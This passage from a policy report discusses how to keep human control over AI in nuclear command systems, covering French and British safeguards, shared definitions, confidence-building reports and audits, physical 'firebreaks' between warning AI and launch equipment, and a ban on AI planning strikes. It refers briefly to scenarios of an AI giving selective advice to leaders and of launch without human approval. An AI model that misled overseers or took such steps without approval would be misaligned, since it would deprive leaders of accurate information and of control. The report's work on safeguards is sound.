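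France publishes more about its arrangements than most countries. Its defence code sets out a system called *contrôle gouvernemental*, which separates the chain that keeps the weapons secure from the chain that would carry out an order. The government reports to parliament on this system. Britain has a group that audits its deterrent for vulnerabilities, but almost nothing about the group's work is public. Berghofer wants both countries to describe their safeguards in papers for the NPT, but acknowledges that Russia and China might not do the same.

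A classified review has the best record of these proposals, and it is useful even if no rival conducts one. Its weakness is that it has to be done in secret, so even if it fixes a fault, other countries have no reason to believe that the fault is gone. A review could also examine locks and codes thoroughly without covering how a president would get information from a computer, unless its instructions required that.

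### Definitions, reports and firebreaks

Shared definitions would take little effort and would make the existing promises easier to compare. Two governments could both promise human control over NC3 and mean different things, because even that term varies between countries. Su and colleagues write that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American term includes warning, planning and decision-making.

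A useful definition of human control would have to specify at least whether a person must act after the warning arrives and what the system does if that person does nothing. The first point would decide the case where the leaders are dead. Russia has complained about undefined terms, so it has a reason to take part in defining them, and its reaction to a draft would show how serious the complaint is.

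Finding a place to negotiate is harder. Su and colleagues suggest starting with small, achievable goals in existing forums, such as the summits on responsible military AI. Kimball considers those summits too broad for nuclear questions and notes that they lack support from the United States, Russia and China. He wrote in July 2026 that the main nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how to apply the human-in-the-loop principle.

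Other proposals are confidence-building measures, which are steps that reassure rivals without full verification. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes adding independent audits. Governments can easily leave things out of their reports, and foreign auditors would face the same secrecy as inspectors, so national auditors with security clearances seem more realistic. Repeated reports might still be useful, because a government that changed its wording between years would have to explain why.

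Kimball also proposes "firebreaks", barriers built into a command system so that it can't take any step toward nuclear use without human approval. One example is a physical gap between early-warning AI and launch equipment. Firebreaks are a better subject for an agreement than "meaningful control" because engineers can design a gap and auditors can check for it. Such a gap would prevent the launch in the third test case but not the selective advice in the second.

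For that reason Kimball would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or drawing up new strike options during a war. Military planners are likely to resist this ban, since faster planning is one benefit they expect from AI. The ban would also be hard to verify, because a finished plan would look the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that would turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The United States and China could start modestly by extending their 2024 sentence to cover carrying out the decision as well as making it. The United States has already accepted that wording for itself, and neither side would have to reveal any software. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could discuss this change.
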